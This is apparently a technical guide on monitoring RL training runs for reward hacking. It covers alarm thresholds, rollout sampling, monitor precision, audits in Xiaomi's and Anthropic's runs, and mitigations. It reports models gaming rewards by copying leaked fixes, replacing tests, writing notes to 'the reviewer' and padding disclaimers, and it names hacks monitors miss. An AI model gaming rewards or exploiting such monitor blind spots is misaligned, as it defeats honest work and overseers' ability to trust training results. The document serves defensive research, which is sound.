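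Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each of 16 checkpoints has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one during the run is 56%. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to under 4% if the errors at different checkpoints are independent.

If pausing would leave the GPUs idle, the developer can save a checkpoint, let training continue during the investigation, and discard the later steps if the alarm proves correct. Pausing is better if the investigation can use the same GPUs, or if the policy is an agent that could do damage outside its test environment.

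### How many rollouts to check

If an exploit appears in a share $p$ of rollouts, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts include none is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a developer needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 1% exploit this gives 299 rollouts. A handy approximation is $3/p$.

The formula assumes that whoever checks the rollouts will recognise the exploit. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) measured how often GPT-5.4 recognises exploits in transcripts of AI agents, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate transcripts. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of exploits when it could see the agent's full reasoning, 62% when the reasoning had been rewritten without any mention of hacking, and 44% when it saw only actions and their results. At a detection rate of 82%, the required number of rollouts rises to about 360, and at 44% it rises to about 680.

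Rollouts for the same prompt are not independent. If an exploit works on one prompt in 1,000, a batch of 1,568 prompts has a 21% chance of including no prompt where it works, however many rollouts the policy generates for each. Detecting exploits that depend on the prompt therefore requires sampling more prompts.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 rollouts contain an exploit, and a monitor catches 95% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts. It flags 95 rollouts with exploits and 198 honest ones, so only 32% of its 293 flags are correct. With GPT-5.4's results on the agent transcripts, the share of correct flags would be 14% with full reasoning and 8% with actions only.

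With a batch of 25,000 rollouts, the first monitor would raise about 730 flags per step, far too many for people to read. A more expensive judge can check the flags before people do. If it confirms 90% of the real exploits and 5% of the false alarms, the share of flags that are real exploits rises from 32% before the check to 90% among those it confirms, provided the judge and the monitor don't tend to make the same mistakes.

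A developer can still estimate how common the exploit is without checking any flags. With $f$ for the share of rollouts flagged, TPR for the share of exploits that the monitor catches and FPR for the share of honest rollouts it flags, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Here $f$ is 2.93%, and (2.93 − 2) / (95 − 2) gives the true rate of 1%. With 10,000 rollouts, sampling error puts the estimate between about 0.65% and 1.35%. An error in the assumed false-positive rate can matter more. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same number of flags would give an estimated exploit rate of only about 0.5%.

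False-positive rates are often uncertain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's activation monitor raised 14 false alarms on 275 clean answers, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 8%. That monitor would be good enough to detect a spreading exploit, but not to measure an exploit that appears in only 1% of answers.

### Fixing thresholds before the run

The developer should write down each alarm threshold, and what to do when it is crossed, before training starts. Anyone who has seen a run's curves can find a threshold that would have given an early warning in that run, but this is little evidence that the same threshold will work in the next one.

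The planned false-positive rate may not hold once the run begins. Wong and colleagues trained an activation monitor on examples of deception from unrelated tasks and set its threshold to flag 5% of honest examples. On coding problems, it flagged 9.6% of honest answers and caught 51% of hacks. A lower threshold, meant to flag 10% of honest examples, flagged 39.7% of honest answers. A developer who relied on the planned 5% rate would have estimated a 10% exploit rate in a run with no exploits.

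One solution is to measure the false-positive rate on rollouts from the first 15 or 20 steps, when a new exploit should still be very rare, then freeze the threshold. Reading a small random sample of flags later in the run will show whether the rate has changed.

An alarm also needs testing on several seeds, because runs with identical settings can turn out differently. In one set of ten unmonitored coding runs, six learned to hack and four did not. If the developer tested an alarm only on one of those four, it would appear to work even if it could never sound. If a safeguard fails in 40% of runs, three test runs have a 22% chance of showing no failure. Even ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 26%.

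Running ten seeds is practical for a small model, since each of these runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours. For a very large run, the developer will have to test the alarms on smaller models and then recheck the false-positive rate in the first steps of the large run.

Written thresholds also help when people would rather not stop the run. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left them in use for longer. This mistake is easy to make when most flags are false.

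### Auditing in a large run

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, monitored a training run that cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, about 25,000 in total, and two thirds of the tasks involved coding. A common exploit was to download a newer release of the software the agent was supposed to repair and copy the fix from it.

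Most of the work came before training. Xiaomi removed files that could reveal solutions, deleted later versions from each project's history and restricted network access. It then had an AI agent search the environments for exploits, closed those the agent found, and repeated the process until it could find no more. The agent found many exploits that had not appeared in earlier training.

During training, Xiaomi regularly audited rollouts offline and used the results to improve the environments. On many coding tasks, a grader agent also compared all 16 attempts. If it found evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero before the advantages were calculated. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass and the grader confirms that one of the 8 copied the answer. That attempt's advantage, measured as reward minus the group mean, falls from 0.50 to −0.44,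 and the advantage of each of the other 7 passing attempts rises to 0.56.

The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. At that rate, up to 500 rollouts per step could have been confirmed hacks, but none of those would have earned any reward. The hacks that the grader missed are a greater concern because they kept their full reward. A logged share of 2% would mean a true share of 2.4% if the grader confirmed 82% of hacks, and 20% if it confirmed 10%. Hacks that involved no leaked answer, such as code written to pass only the particular tests, might not have been counted at all.

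A monitor used as a training signal can lose its value as a monitor. Because the grader's verdicts changed the reward, a low count late in the run is weaker evidence than the same count from an auditor with no effect on training.

If two auditors check the same sample independently, their results can be used to estimate how many hacks both missed. Suppose the first finds 300 hacks, the second finds 200, and 150 of these are the same. The second auditor caught half of the hacks the first one found, so it probably caught about half of all the hacks, which puts the total at about 400. Together they found 350, so about 50 remain undetected. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate will be too low if both auditors tend to miss the same kinds of hack.

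Another approach is to test the monitor on known hacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a key part of the company's training monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks it was tested on, often enough to rate them as severe problems. It missed hacks such as doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Both could easily arise when training against a learned reward, so the monitor may detect a smaller share of hacks there.

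### Repairing the reward and rolling back

If the developer knows which part of the reward is at fault, repairing it is usually the best response. In the biography runs, the repair was to change one weight, and runs with equal weights reached a correctness score of 0.49. The best monitor-based method, which kept the faulty weight, reached 0.32, although it stopped the policy from filling biographies with false claims. Anthropic also treats fixing the underlying cause as the right response to hacks found during training.

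A repair doesn't necessarily erase the exploit from the policy, as the quick relapse in Beigi and colleagues' experiment showed. Rolling back to an old enough checkpoint avoids this. In the earlier example of steady growth, an exploit that appeared in 10% of rollouts had appeared in 0.1% only 47 steps before, so the developer must have kept checkpoints from well before the exploit became visible.

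In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and changed the environments responsible.

This didn't solve the wider problem, because Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after repairing it. Rolling back without a repair would achieve little, since the policy would train on the same faulty reward again.

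### Filtering, easier tasks and penalties

If nobody can find the cause, or a repair would take too long, the developer can filter flagged rollouts out of the update, change the tasks or subtract a penalty from the reward. Wong and colleagues compared all three, with ten seeds for each setting. They used the biographies, coding problems where a program could replace the function that tested it, and medical questions where an answer earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.

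Filtering can fail even with perfect labels. On the coding problems, Wong and colleagues removed every rollout that met their definition of a hack, and four of ten runs still learned to hack. A program counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Correct programs that replaced the tests stayed in the batch, so training continued to reinforce replacing the tests. A filter should therefore target the behaviour itself, whether or not the answer is right.

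A monitor used for filtering should also catch most hacks, even if that means many false positives. On the medical questions, one activation monitor caught only 18% of hacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of honest answers. At a lower threshold, it caught 75% but flagged 48% of honest answers. Filtering at the lower threshold, combined with easier questions, cut the hacking rate by 22 percentage points, to about the level of runs without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. Such a threshold would trigger far too many false alarms, so a developer who uses one monitor for both filtering and alarms needs two thresholds.

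Easier tasks reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs learned to hack on coding problems that the starting policy solved 20% of the time. On problems it solved 49% of the time, six runs learned to hack, and they began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking as well as delaying it. A simulator such as SimHack can help in choosing the order of tasks.

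The effect of a penalty also depends on how hard the tasks are. A program that passed the tests earned 3.5, one that compiled but failed earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. Suppose a monitor makes random errors on 10% of rollouts. A successful hack then earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt at a problem that the policy solves with probability $s$ earns 0.5 + 3$s$ − 0.3. The two are equal when $s$ is 20%, so hacking earns more on any harder problem. The typical solve rate when hacking broke out was about 35%, at which an honest attempt would earn 1.25.

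Real monitors did worse than this calculation suggests, and most coding runs with a simple penalty still learned to hack. A monitor's accuracy before training predicted the result poorly. Two judge models were each right on about 85% of test cases, but policies trained with penalties from one solved 19.4% of problems, while those trained with the other solved 12.7%. Raising the penalty suppressed more hacking, but at the highest setting, with penalties proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that solved almost nothing.

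With a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier tasks, judge-based methods cut hacking by 23 points on the medical questions and by 86 points on the biographies. The best method using an activation monitor cut it by only 9 points on the biographies.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier benchmark with one coding and one medical environment, had more encouraging results. Its best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, although their best medical result comes close. They tested only one small model, which answered without written reasoning, and only loopholes they already knew about. It seems reasonable to use filtering and easier tasks to limit the damage while looking for the cause,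 and to use penalties only when a repair is impossible.

### A monitor kept out of training

Whichever response the developer chooses, at least one monitor should have no influence on the reward or on which rollouts enter the update. It should preferably use a different model and different training examples from the monitors that have such influence. Anthropic treats its training monitors like a held-out test set. When one detects a problem, the company builds a small separate evaluation that reproduces the problem, develops the fix against that evaluation, and takes the training data for the fix from a third source.

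Monitoring can take little extra compute. Checking 299 rollouts covers about 1% of one step's output in a run the size of Xiaomi's, though a monitor that misses many exploits needs a larger sample. Keeping the monitor separate also takes engineering work. Anthropic tries to keep its models' written reasoning out of the reward, but a technical error let reward code read it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes.

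The larger drawback is that the developer can't use the separate monitor to filter the training batch, because removing the rollouts it flags would make the monitor part of training. If it catches an exploit that the other monitors miss, the agent keeps earning reward from that exploit until someone pauses the run or fixes the cause. The developer therefore needs people available to investigate the monitor's alarms quickly.
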